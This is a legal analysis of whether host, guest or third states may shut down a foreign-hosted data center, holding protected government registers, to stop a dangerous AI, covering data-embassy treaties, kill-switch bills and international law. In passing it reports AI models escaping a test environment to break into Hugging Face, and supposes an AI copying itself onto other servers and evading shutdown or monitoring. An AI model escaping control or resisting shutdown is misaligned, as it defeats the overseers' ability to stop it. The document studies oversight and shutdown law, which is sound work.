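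It mentions attacks in more than one place. A ministry that kept its live register at one Gulf site and its standby at another could have lost both in the same war. The six-hour recovery in the invented case assumes that whatever closed P's building did not affect the second site.

### What encryption can't do

Encryption protects G's secrets from P, from the police in host state H and from thieves, but it can't keep the register available. Nobody can use an encrypted disk while the data center is shut down, and a bomb destroys encrypted records as easily as unencrypted ones.

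Encryption can make a shutdown worse. If G keeps its only key on a server in P's building, a power cut locks G out of encrypted copies stored elsewhere. Police also can't tell from encrypted contents which disks belong to G, so they may seize more disks than they need and keep them longer.

Encryption does help indirectly. A government can store unreadable copies in places it wouldn't trust with readable ones, so it can keep more copies. Those extra copies would let G recover its data after losing P's building, provided it also had a key somewhere else.

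### Estonia's live cloud and Ukraine's scattered copies

Until 2026, a power cut at Estonia's site in Luxembourg would have left the country's registers running at home without a backup, the loss described in the first row of the table. Estonia has now added a live government cloud, which moves at least some agencies further down the table. An agency that runs the same service in both countries could keep running it from Tallinn alone after a shutdown in Luxembourg, but a service that runs only in Luxembourg would stop.

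A shutdown could disrupt services far beyond the data center itself. On 17 December 2025, a configuration error at an Estonian data center disrupted the state portal, the national login service and X-tee, the network through which Estonian agencies and companies query one another's databases, according to *No Christmas peace in cyberspace in December*, a monthly review by Estonia's Information System Authority. In such an outage, a hospital may be unable to log in or look up a patient even though its own computers work. If Estonia ran its login service only from Luxembourg, a shutdown there would also disrupt services hosted in Tallinn.

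A shutdown would hurt Estonia most after an occupation or a disaster at home, when the data center in Luxembourg would be running the state's services and there might be no second site. The move to live services would also help Estonia most in that situation.

Ukraine has spread its data among several foreign companies and, for some systems, several places, so losing one building should harm it less. Allan Allmere, the Estonian infrastructure adviser, warns governments against relying on one location or one provider. He told ITPro that three American companies hold 71% of the European cloud market. He also advises governments to avoid the big providers' custom tools, because software that depends on those tools is hard to move. This affects how quickly G can recover, since a copy of its data at another company is of little use on Monday afternoon if the register's software runs only on P's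 system.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that G keeps copies in three buildings and that each has a 1% chance of a shutdown in any year. The chance that G loses at least one site is about 3%, up from 1% with a single building. If the shutdowns are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. G would have more interruptions but would be far less likely to lose the register.

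The weak point is the assumption that the shutdowns are unrelated. If P holds all three copies, a dispute with P or a fault in its account system could cut G off from all of them. If an AI had spread to several of P's sites, P might close them together. An intruder with a ministry's passwords, as in the 2024 attack on Ukraine's justice registers, might reach every copy connected to the ministry's systems. Dispersal also does not protect any register that a ministry never copied twice. Ukraine's rules let each ministry decide how often to make backups, so the country's exposure probably varies a good deal between registers.

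### Who knows whose data is in the building?

Even a data center's operator may not know how many systems a shutdown has disabled. After the fire in Daejeon, officials announced that 647 systems were down, which The Korea Times (2025) divided into 436 services for the public and 211 internal networks. Thirteen days after the fire, officials corrected the total to 709, even though they were counting their own government's systems in its own building. The committee traces such problems partly to a division of labour in which the center ran the equipment and the ministries ran the software, so nobody had an overview of the risks. Cloud providers and their customers divide the work in much the same way.

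In the invented case, P knows which accounts use which machines. It may not know that an account in the name of a software contractor holds G's register, or whether the encrypted files are a spare copy or the last one. G knows how important the register is, but if it rents from an ordinary cloud provider, it probably doesn't know which building the register is in. H knows about G's data if the two governments have an agreement or if G has told it. State X, which wants the AI stopped, knows what is public.

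Anyone can look up the internet address of a government website, and some cloud companies publish which addresses belong to which region. X could therefore learn that some of G's live services run in the area of P's building, though not always in which building. X could not find a backup this way if it travels over a private line. An outsider relying on public information is most likely to find the services whose loss citizens would notice first, and to miss the archive that G could never replace.

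Governments could publish more about the data they keep abroad. Estonia has announced which country hosts its data embassy and which ten datasets it chose to keep there. The Tony Blair Institute wants citizens to know what their government hosts abroad, who can access it and which law applies. The same information would help H or X avoid harming G by accident. It would also help an enemy choose targets, so a country at war has good reason to keep the data centers' addresses secret.

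A published list could also go out of date overnight. If an attack at home left the copy in P's building as the only clean one, the list would still describe it as a backup.

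## May the host country shut down a building that holds protected data?

A host state that has signed a treaty like Estonia's may take any step to stop the AI that doesn't affect the guest state's room or connections. Shutting down the whole building would probably break the treaty, though the host could make some arguments from the text. If the guest state has only a contract with the provider, international law barely limits the host, and what the host's officials may order depends on its own statutes.

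The invented case has two versions. In the first, H has rented a room in P's building for G and made G the same promises that Luxembourg made in the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. In the second, G only rents servers from P, as Ukraine's ministries do from foreign cloud companies. In both, H wants to stop the AI company's system, which is attacking state X. The table gives the likely answers under international law. They are inferences from the texts, since no court seems to have ruled on any of these steps.

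| What H does | G has a treaty like Estonia's | G has only a contract with P |
|---|---|---|
| Orders P to suspend the AI's account | Lawful | Lawful |
| Orders P to isolate the AI's servers | Lawful | Lawful, though G loses service if it shares those servers |
| Cuts the building's network | Probably a breach if G's line goes down too | Probably lawful |
| Cuts the building's power | Probably a breach of the duty to provide a working room | Probably lawful |
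| Enters the AI company's room and seizes its equipment | Lawful | Lawful, but G may claim protection for any of its data on the same disks |
| Enters G's room | A breach without G's approval, which H may presume in some emergencies | Lawful, unless the space counts as G's premises |
| Destroys the site | A breach | A breach only if G's data has some protection under the general rules |

### Steps that reach only the AI

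The treaty protects G's room, equipment, data and communications. Another customer's account is none of these, so H may order P to suspend it, or to isolate the AI company's servers, without asking G. Police may also pass G's door and remove the racks in the next room. If both rooms share an electrical circuit, the police have to check that they aren't disconnecting G as well.

The problem is harder if the AI has copied itself onto G's servers. Article 6 treats data as Estonian archives if it was "stored by the Republic of Estonia in the premises". A program that an intruder put there doesn't fit that description, so the copy of the AI is probably not an archive. It is still running on G's machine, in a room that H may not search. H could disconnect the machine from outside the room, but this would restrict G's communications. The only solution that avoids these problems is for G's administrators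 to delete the program or agree to the disconnection, so H needs to be able to reach them.

H can't avoid its duties by ordering P to shut down the building, because the order makes the shutdown H's act. Even if P shuts it down on its own initiative, H may still be in breach of Article 2, which makes H responsible for providing a working room, whoever owns the building.

### Cutting the building's network

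Article 6 bans restrictions on the room's communications, but the ban might cover only reading, filtering and confiscating them. G would answer that the same sentence bans censorship separately, so the ban on restrictions must cover something more, such as disconnection.

H would point to the next paragraph, on interruptions caused by force majeure, which gives the guest state high priority for repairs. The drafters evidently expected some interruptions, so H could conclude that the treaty doesn't guarantee a constant connection. But H would be cutting the connection deliberately, and that paragraph concerns interruptions that nobody chose. G has the stronger argument, particularly if it runs a live service from the room.

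H can often avoid the dispute. If G uses a private connection, as Estonia does for its backups, P can cut the lines the AI uses and leave G's alone. This works only if P knows which cable is which and G's line doesn't run through equipment that P is switching off. A live service is harder to spare because citizens usually reach it over the public internet. If the AI has spread to G's servers, it could escape through G's open line.

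### Cutting the power

P can switch off the building's power without entering G's room. Article 3 describes inviolability as exemption from search, requisition, attachment and execution, and a power cut is none of these. G could argue for a broader meaning. Raab-Gray and Marelli note that lawyers have understood the ban on interfering with international organizations to cover physical force near their premises and heavy administrative processes, so a host can violate it without entering the premises. But the agreements they discuss expressly forbid interference, and the Estonian treaty does not use that word.

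G's best argument is the promise in Article 2 to provide the room "in full working condition". H could reply that this covers only the room's condition at handover. But the article also says the room is for hosting Estonian data and information systems, and a system can't run without electricity. The argument is weaker if G keeps only a backup there, because disks retain data without power. The length of the shutdown also matters, since a tribunal would probably forgive an hour more easily than a week.

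Article 4 obliges H to protect the room from damage. A power cut normally leaves the disks intact, though an abrupt one can corrupt a database that is being written to. H's measures are good enough if they match the protection it gives itself. G would have little ground to complain of unequal treatment if H's own ministries had servers in the building and lost power too, but it would have a strong case if H had moved its own services out beforehand without telling G.

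Luxembourg's treaties with Estonia and the ICRC differ in how they protect the supplies that a server room needs. Estonia's gives priority to communications but not to electricity or cooling. The ICRC's protects cabling and the power distribution units that feed electricity to the racks, even if the ICRC only rents them, and it bars Luxembourg from interfering with them by "any other action". An official who switched off the ICRC's distribution unit would clearly break this rule. If the official instead cut power to the whole building, the unit would stop working without being touched. The broad wording favours the ICRC in that case too, but it wouldn't help G, because Estonia's treaty doesn't contain it.

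A deliberate power cut that lasted for days would probably breach Article 2 without violating the room. That is a less serious accusation against H than breaking into a protected archive. G could demand that H restore the power and later ask arbitrators for compensation.

### Is a dangerous AI an "emergency"?

H may presume G's approval to enter the room in a fire or another emergency that requires "immediate protective measures" and could endanger safety. An AI that tampered with the building's cooling or batteries would be similar enough to a fire that nobody would object. An AI that was only stealing money or files would not obviously endanger anyone's safety. The difficult case is an AI that harms people somewhere else, for example by disabling hospital systems in X.

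The wording favors H, since the clause doesn't confine the danger to the building or to H's territory. Lawmakers have also begun to use the word "emergency" for AI. Alex Sobel's 2026 proposal for British shutdown powers would apply in "an AI security or operational emergency". Luxembourg accepted a narrower clause for Monaco in 2021, then returned to the wider wording for the ICRC in 2022. A tribunal might read this as a deliberate choice, but it is weak evidence of what Estonia and Luxembourg meant in 2017.

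G would reply that fire is the only example in the clause, and that lawyers commonly read a general phrase after an example as covering things of the same kind, such as a flood or a gas leak. Raab-Gray and Marelli's explanation of the almost identical ICRC clause supports this reading. They explain that somebody has to save the servers when no staff are there. On their explanation, the host may presume approval because any sensible guest would want its servers saved, and G has no similar reason to welcome police hunting for somebody else's AI. The explanation concerns a later treaty, but Estonia and Luxembourg left no definition of an emergency that would support a different reading.

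The clause doesn't settle whether H may still presume approval if G's representative answers the telephone and refuses. If the presumption exists because nobody may be there to answer, it should no longer apply when somebody does. Firefighters may have no time to call, but an AI attack may leave more time. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, went on for days before OpenAI understood what was happening. If H had time to request approval, it would find it difficult to explain why it had presumed it.

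This dispute usually wouldn't matter, because entering G's room does nothing to stop an AI on somebody else's rack. The clause covers emergencies that "require" protective measures, and such an emergency wouldn't require entering G's room. The dispute would matter if the AI had copied itself onto G's servers, or if the only switch for the AI's power were in G's room. If the AI were attacking hospitals from G's machines and nobody at G could be reached, H would have a good case for going in, but it would still have to leave G's data alone.

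The exception lifts only the ban on entry, so H would still have to reconcile cutting the power from outside with its promise of a working room. H might argue that if it may enter the room, it may also take the milder step of cutting the power. But a power cut isn't milder for G, because it always stops the register, while firefighters can sometimes do their work with the servers running.

### Can the host call it force majeure?

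If an AI brought down the building or the electricity grid that feeds it, that could count as force majeure, which the treaty defines as an unforeseeable event beyond the parties' control.

The definition is much harder to apply to a power cut that H orders to stop an AI. The AI may be beyond H's control, but H could keep supplying power to the room and chooses not to because it has decided that stopping the AI matters more. H would also struggle to call the danger unforeseeable after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and American lawmakers proposed a shutdown law. If H had let an AI company into the building without giving G separate circuits, G could call that negligence.

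Even genuine force majeure would excuse little, because the treaty's only rule about it adds to H's duties instead of suspending them. But the definition refers to obligations under "any regulation pertaining to" the agreement, so the lease or the service-level agreement may use the same term and excuse an outage under its own terms.

H could try to excuse a breach of the treaty itself by pleading necessity under general international law, which covers a breach that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. This plea would be hard to use for a building-wide power cut while P could still isolate the AI's servers, but H would have a better claim if P had tried and failed.

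### When G has only a contract

Without a treaty, G has little basis in general international law for a claim against H's government, and G's contract binds only P. Ukraine's rules leave the force majeure terms of such contracts to the parties. If H orders P to cut the power, P will probably claim the order was an event beyond its control. If P cuts the power on its own judgment, G can argue that P had a choice. P therefore has a reason to wait for a written order, and the AI can continue its attack in the meantime.

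H's own law then decides who may give that order, how broad it may be, and who can challenge it. G is probably an ordinary customer for these purposes. It could sue in H's courts, but even if a court accepted the case, it might not hear it until after the power was back on.

### Powers to order a shutdown

A government doesn't always need a new law to stop an AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from access to Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough, so it withdrew the model from every customer in every country three days after the launch, according to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*. P would have the same difficulty separating its customers if H ordered it to disconnect the AI company and the company shared its circuits with G. However,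 the Commerce Department restricted access to a model and did not close a data center, and blocking users would not necessarily stop an AI that was acting on its own.

An American bill would create a power aimed directly at dangerous AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the largest AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down its system after finding that one of several kinds of incident had occurred:

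- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

A company that disobeyed would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

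If H were the United States, G's register would be fairly safe from this power. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the order goes to the AI company and that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. But in the invented case, the AI company hasn't stopped its system. The bill provides for fines, inspections and lawsuits if the company can't or won't obey, and it doesn't let the government order a separate provider such as P to act. The government would then need some other power over the building, and G would lose whatever protection the bill had given it.

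The bill doesn't mention foreign governments' data. Officials would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules on shutdown capability, but a foreign population register might not count. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", a test based on the danger and not on the harm to bystanders. The company would have to warn the AI's users and operators, but not other customers with servers in the same building.

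It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI had lost control of the environment. The bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters may not have had that kind of accident in mind.

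In the UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let the government take "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre". Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed adding it to a bill on cyber security. The wording is awkward for a case like P's, where a tenant uses the AI and the data center only houses it. Read strictly, it might not let a minister stop just the AI, so the minister would have to close the whole building or do nothing. A court would probably read the wording more generously, and the drafters could easily fix it.

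Under the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data center operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge a decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Because only the operators have these rights, G would depend on P to pass on the warning and might have no say in whether P went to court. The condition for reopening could also keep G's register offline after the AI had stopped, while P satisfied officials about a system that G had nothing to do with.

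Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords were also calling for emergency powers. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government resisted a kill-switch amendment by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

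The government's own proposals concentrate on finding out what AI systems are doing. On 19 October it put forward an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A government that could inspect the AI in P's building would be better placed to order the narrowest step that would work. The bill would also make data centers of one megawatt or more an essential service, with duties to keep them secure, so a minister using Sobel's power would be closing buildings that the same law requires operators to keep running.

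Singapore has gone furthest towards protecting the service. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), which had its first reading on 8 September, would license large data centers and the main providers of digital infrastructure. Its emergency section would let a minister order any person or organisation to take measures against a threat to the continuous provision of such a service. The threat must put Singapore's security, economy, foreign relations or similar interests in serious and imminent danger. If the AI were bringing down P's cloud in Singapore, the minister could probably order P to isolate it. If the AI were only attacking X, the section wouldn't apply, because X's losses don't threaten the service. The section is also a poor basis for shutting down the building, because it is meant to keep the service running.

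The section still poses a risk to a guest state, because an order under it takes effect despite any "right, privilege or immunity" conferred by law or contract, except for legally privileged information. People who carry out the order in good faith would face no civil liability, so G couldn't recover its losses from P. The bill also lets officials require providers to tell affected users how to protect themselves from a cyber threat, but this covers only "users in Singapore", which would probably exclude a ministry in another country.

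A clause like this can't release Singapore from a treaty, because a state may not use its own legislation to excuse breaking one. If Singapore had given G a data embassy, G could still complain to Singapore's government about the breach, whatever Singapore's courts decided. A guest state with only a contract would have no other promise to rely on.

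## May another country shut it down without the host's consent?

Another state usually may not shut down the AI without the host state's consent. It needs that consent for anything it does in the data center, unless it can rely on countermeasures, necessity, self-defense or a decision of the UN Security Council. The treaty between the host state and the guest state, whose data is stored there, adds little to these limits because the intervening state didn't sign it. But the intervening state may owe the guest state some duties directly, and a justification for breaching its duties to the host doesn't automatically cover its duties to the guest.

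### Does the treaty protect G's data from outsiders?

Treaties bind only the states that make them. Austria applied this principle to data embassies in a 2024 statement on cyber operations. It considers the infrastructure in a data embassy inviolable, but says data embassy agreements don't bind third parties. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn that works with NATO, reproduces the statement in *Diplomatic and consular law*.

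G could fall back on embassy law, which nearly every state accepts. It would have to show that a population register belongs to an embassy's archive, which is doubtful, and that embassy law restrains countries other than the host.

The question of whether protections for diplomatic premises bind third countries came up in April 2024, when Israel bombed an Iranian diplomatic complex in Damascus. According to Nepal Page's *Israel bombed an Iranian Embassy complex. Is that allowed?*, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter University, said that the law of diplomatic relations did not bind Israel with regard to Iran's embassy in Syria, because it sets out the duties of the receiving state. The day after the bombing, a senior UN official, Khaled Khiari, told the Security Council that states must respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises (Khiari (2024), in *Inviolability of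 diplomatic and consular premises and personnel must be respected*). Both sides can cite the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which declares the premises inviolable without specifying which states are bound, then gives the receiving state a special duty to protect them. The National Interest's *Amid Israel-Iran Strikes, International Law is Eroding* notes that the articles on premises do not explicitly extend to third countries.

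The diplomatic convention is less favourable to G on stored data. Article 40 requires third states to protect official correspondence in transit. The legal scholar Thibault Moulin infers that the convention bars outsiders from spying on diplomatic data in transit, but not on data stored on a computer. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts disagreed about whether outsiders must respect archives stored on private servers. No court has tested diplomatic immunity in cyberspace, according to the newsletter Ambassador at Large.

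Moulin writes about spying, but his reasoning also covers switching servers off, as X wants to do. A rule that doesn't apply to X doesn't forbid it from reading a file or deleting it. Oddly, his reasoning also means that if G's backups counted as official correspondence, X would have to leave them alone while they crossed its territory on the way to P's building, but not after they arrived.

Unwritten law could fill the gap if enough states treated the protection as binding on everybody. *Hacking International Organizations* (Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, Lieber Institute, 2021) makes that argument for international organizations. The UN's convention on privileges and immunities has 162 parties, and later treaties repeat its provisions, often word for word. The paper concludes that the protections now bind even states that belong to none of the organizations concerned. G has no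 similar set of treaties to cite. Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia, Monaco and the Red Cross all have the same host, and Austria's remark about third parties suggests that governments don't yet see a general rule in them.

### What X owes H

H's claim against X is much simpler, because a state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory. The *Tallinn Manual* allows this only with the other government's consent or a specific basis in international law. The rule also covers remote action. *Data Extraterritoriality*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports that the manual's experts considered a state to be enforcing its law abroad when it hacks into a suspect's computer there. X's police therefore can't lawfully log in to the AI's servers from their own offices and stop the program.

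If P has its head office in X, X could instead order P to suspend the AI company's account, which P's staff can do without anyone from X touching a machine in H. Whether this counts as acting inside H is disputed. When the US government ordered Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Dublin, Ireland did not consent and told the court that it had an interest in its own sovereignty. An appeals court ruled for Microsoft because the data was in Ireland, but judges elsewhere in the United States held that similar warrants to Yahoo and Google were domestic because the companies would fetch the data from American offices. The *Tallinn Manual* is closer to the second view. These cases concerned reading data, but the argument about where the act takes place would be much the same for suspending an account.

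This route is best for G because P can pick out the right customer, but few countries can use it. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies were the only identified operators, by investment value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in 8. Foreign operators from other countries ran 12% of the projects but accounted for almost none of the investment. Unless X is the United States or China, it will probably have to ask H, or ask P's home government to give the order.

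Any operation more forceful than a login carries greater legal risk. CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* gives the example of a cyber operation that badly damages a power station and causes a blackout of several hours, which Austria calls an unlawful use of force. If X disabled P's building by wrecking its generators through the network, H could make the same accusation, though the damage would be smaller.

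### What X owes G

Austria thinks that if one country keeps a data embassy in another, a cyber operation destroying the data may breach the sovereignty of both countries. The country that owns the data would then also have a claim of its own. According to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*, Austria was the first state to take this position.

This reasoning comes from a test in the *Tallinn Manual* that several states have adopted. An operation can violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territory or by interfering with an inherently governmental function. The servers are in H, so H can object that its territory was infringed. Keeping a population register is a function of G's government, and a shutdown interferes with it wherever the servers are. The shutdown also affects G's territory, where hospitals and election officials can't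 look people up.

Austria's sentence about data embassies concerns destruction, and X may only want to cut the power. But Austria says elsewhere in the statement that an operation that temporarily prevents access to essential government services may also violate sovereignty. G could cite both passages to argue that cutting the power would violate its sovereignty. Its case would be weaker if the building held only a backup, since nobody would lose access to a service.

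The argument about government functions does not depend on a treaty, so a country in Ukraine's position could use it for data held under an ordinary cloud contract. Austria didn't go that far. In a 2020 speech reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Israel (2020)*, Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, asked whether a government's interest in protecting data it keeps with a foreign cloud provider would not also be a sovereign interest, but he did not answer the question.

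Some governments would reject this argument. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a standalone rule that a cyber operation can break. If X took Britain's view, it would deny owing G anything unless the shutdown amounted to something worse, such as force or unlawful intervention. Intervention normally requires coercion, and X isn't trying to make G do anything. An election might be an exception. Schöndorf agreed with American officials that a cyber operation interfering with another country's ability to hold an election clearly breaks the rule against intervention, and their wording includes no test of the attacker's purpose. X would therefore be wise to check whether G has an election coming up.

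### Whose consent does X need?

If the host country consents to another country's action, that action does not violate the host's territory. The host's consent is enough for a step that affects only the AI company, such as isolating its servers.

H can't waive G's rights, however. Under a treaty like Estonia's, only G's representative can approve entry to the room. Suppose H invites a team from X to search every room in the building. Article 3 of the Estonian treaty bars only Luxembourg's officials, so on a literal reading it does not cover X's team. But Article 4 obliges the host to protect the room against any intrusion, so H would break the treaty by inviting one. Monaco's agreement is clearer because it also bars the officials of every other country.

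The same applies if X cuts the building's power with H's agreement. That agreement gives X a good defense against a complaint from H, but H still has to justify to G letting X turn off a room that H promised to keep working. G could also complain directly to X if X owes G a duty to respect its government functions.

X can't use the clause that lets H presume G's approval in an emergency, because the clause is part of an agreement between H and G. H might be able to bring technicians from X when its own officials go in, if the emergency is real and H lacks the skills, but the Estonian text doesn't cover this.

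G's consent would often be easy to get, because G doesn't benefit from the AI and a short warning could spare it most of the loss. G could agree on condition that the power comes back within a day, or that X first lets G start the service at a second site. But X may not know which government to ask. P knows its customers but has probably promised not to name them, so the request may have to go through H.

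Consent is hard to establish if G is under occupation. Two governments might claim to speak for it, and the occupier could readily agree to the destruction of a register that proves who the citizens are and what they own. Estonia's agreement covers this problem for the return of its equipment, which Luxembourg must keep until a legal representative appears. X would need to be similarly cautious about a message from G's capital giving consent.

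### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to press another state to stop breaching international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lawyers call the Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts treat much of the text as a statement of customary law.

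X can take a countermeasure only if H has breached a duty. The program attacking X belongs to an AI company that is not part of H's government, so the question is whether H had a duty to stop the attack. Austria considers that a state must take all reasonable measures to stop harmful cyber operations from its territory once it knows or should know about them. It gives the example of a criminal group that encrypts another country's foreign ministry files, and a host that refuses to investigate when the victim asks. On this view, H would be in breach if it likewise refused to investigate, but not if it made a proper effort to stop the AI and failed. Israel denies that any such duty binds states in cyberspace. On its view, H would have broken no rule, so X could not take a countermeasure.

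If H is in breach, Article 49 allows X to take countermeasures only against H. A countermeasure excuses what X does to H, but not a breach of a duty that X owes G, which has done nothing wrong. If Austria is right that X owes G such a duty, X can't defend the destruction of G's register by pointing to H's failure. If X owes G no duty, G suffers a loss but has no legal complaint, like a trader when two other countries close their border.

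Article 50 probably doesn't help G. It requires a state taking countermeasures to respect the inviolability of diplomatic archives, but it only preserves duties that X already has. If Moulin is right that the convention doesn't protect stored data from third states, X has no such duty for Article 50 to preserve. A register that G's interior ministry runs is also probably not a diplomatic archive.

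Other conditions help G indirectly. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Isolating servers or cutting power for a day fits that requirement much better than wiping the disks. X must normally call on H to stop the breach and announce its planned countermeasure, although Austria accepts that an urgent case may not allow time. Israel, Britain and the United States see no absolute duty to announce a cyber countermeasure in advance. Even where the duty applies, X owes the notice to H, so G will hear nothing unless H passes it on.

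X also can't prepare for a shutdown too early. In Austria's view, countermeasures can't justify planting "logic bombs" (hidden programs that an operator can trigger later) in another country's networks before any wrongful act has happened. That objection would apply to a concealed off switch installed in P's building in case an AI someday misbehaves.

### Necessity and the three kinds of loss

X could plead necessity even if H has breached no obligation. Under Article 25, the plea could excuse X's act if the act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act also must not seriously damage an essential interest of any state to which X owes the duty it is breaking, or of the international community as a whole.

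X faces the same difficulty as H would in meeting the "only way" requirement. It would have to show that it had asked H as well as P to isolate the AI's servers, and that both had refused, failed or been too slow.

Under the second condition, harm to G's register could defeat the plea, but only if X owes an obligation to G. When X trespasses on H's territory, it breaches an obligation to H, so the text protects H's essential interests. Austria's position implies that the same act also breaches a duty to G, which would bring G's register into the test. On the British view, X needs no excuse for what it does to G. G would then have to argue that losing a national register harms the international community as a whole, and that argument seems weak.

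If X does owe G a duty and has run out of narrower steps, the outcome depends on what the building holds. The table gives likely answers for a cyber operation that cuts the power and for one that erases every disk to remove the AI.

| What P's building holds for G | X cuts the power for three days | X erases the disks |
|---|---|---|
| A backup, with the original working at home | Unlikely to defeat the plea, unless G is at war | Unlikely to defeat it if G can make a new copy |
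| The live register, with a recent copy at a second site | Unlikely to defeat it, though an outage during an election might | G loses some entries, probably too few to defeat it |
| The only surviving copy | Could defeat it | Almost certainly defeats it |

These are inferences from the wording of Article 25. The bottom right cell is the hardest. Read literally, the condition sets a limit and involves no weighing of harms, so X would have no excuse for erasing G's only register even if the AI were shutting down X's hospitals. Lawyers also describe the condition as a weighing of interests, and a tribunal that weighed them might accept the loss of a register to prevent many deaths. It would then ask why X erased the disks when a power cut would also have stopped the AI.

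X can't reliably tell from public information which row applies, so it would need to ask G before acting, through H if necessary. A tribunal would be unlikely to excuse a state for misjudging the harm if it could have learned the facts with a phone call.

Even if X's plea of necessity succeeds, it leaves open whether X must pay for the damage, so G could still claim the cost of rebuilding. X can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, for instance because its own agencies had commissioned the AI. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, such as bombing the building, because the ban on the use of force is a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states may not set aside.

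### Self-defense

Force could be lawful if the AI's operation amounts to an armed attack. Austria requires significant death or injury, or substantial material damage, and accepts that a series of smaller attacks can together count as an armed attack. An AI that steals files from X falls far short of this threshold, but one that disables hospital systems across X and causes deaths might meet it.

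The attacker here isn't a state, and if nobody directs the AI, it is unclear whether there is an attacker or only an accident. Austria accepts self-defense against non-state actors operating from another country if that country shelters or substantially supports them, or if it can't stop them because it has no effective control over the territory. H has police, courts and control of its territory, so on Austria's test X could use force there only if H were protecting the AI company or its system. Schöndorf also accepts self-defense against non-state actors, and his speech doesn't list Austria's conditions.

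G's data matters at the next step, because a response must be necessary and proportionate to ending the attack. If X could stop the AI by disabling one row of racks, destroying the building isn't necessary. If only destruction would work, the loss of G's register should be weighed along with injuries to people on the site, though lawyers have paid far more attention to casualties than to archives. X must also immediately report its actions to the Security Council, where G could object after the event.

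G would find little to cite in the published proposals for stopping a dangerous AI. Those before the US Congress and the British Parliament deal with orders that a government gives at home. Writers on action across borders, such as sabotage of a rival's AI project, mostly discuss collateral damage as deaths and escalation. Some advise building AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this would not protect a register stored on the next rack.

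### If there is a war

Once X and H are at war, the law of armed conflict governs what X may attack, regardless of which side was right to use force. Just Security makes this point about the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026. X may not attack civilian buildings, but it may attack a building that makes an effective contribution to H's military action if disabling it brings a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage.

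The Gulf strikes show how hard it is to apply this to a cloud provider. Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks and said the centers supported American military and intelligence networks (Abuwasel, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, 2026). Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, told Euronews that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful, but that it is very difficult to know what military work, if any, the centers were doing (*Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, 2026). G would face the same uncertainty, because it can't see whether H's army runs an AI system on the next floor. If the army does, the whole building may become a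 lawful target.

A guest state's own data can also endanger the building. Ukraine uses cloud hosting for both government registries and battlefield systems, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). If the two ran in the same foreign building, Russia could argue that the battlefield system made the building a military objective. The registries would remain civilian, but their presence would no longer be enough to protect the building. Damage to them would count only as part of the expected civilian harm. Russia would still have no general right to bomb a country that isn't fighting it, since the rules on targets don't settle whether a state may use force there at all. A government therefore has good reason to keep its registries away from anything its army uses.

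Israel and the Red Cross disagree about how much the loss of a register counts as civilian harm. Israel holds that "only tangible things can constitute objects" under the law of armed conflict. On that view, deleting G's register with malicious software would not be an attack on a civilian object, and the rules on choosing targets would apply only if the deletion was likely to injure people or damage things. Israel treats a mere loss of function the same way. The Red Cross takes the opposite view of essential civilian data, arguing that a law meant to protect civilians would make little sense if it covered paper files but not their digital replacements.

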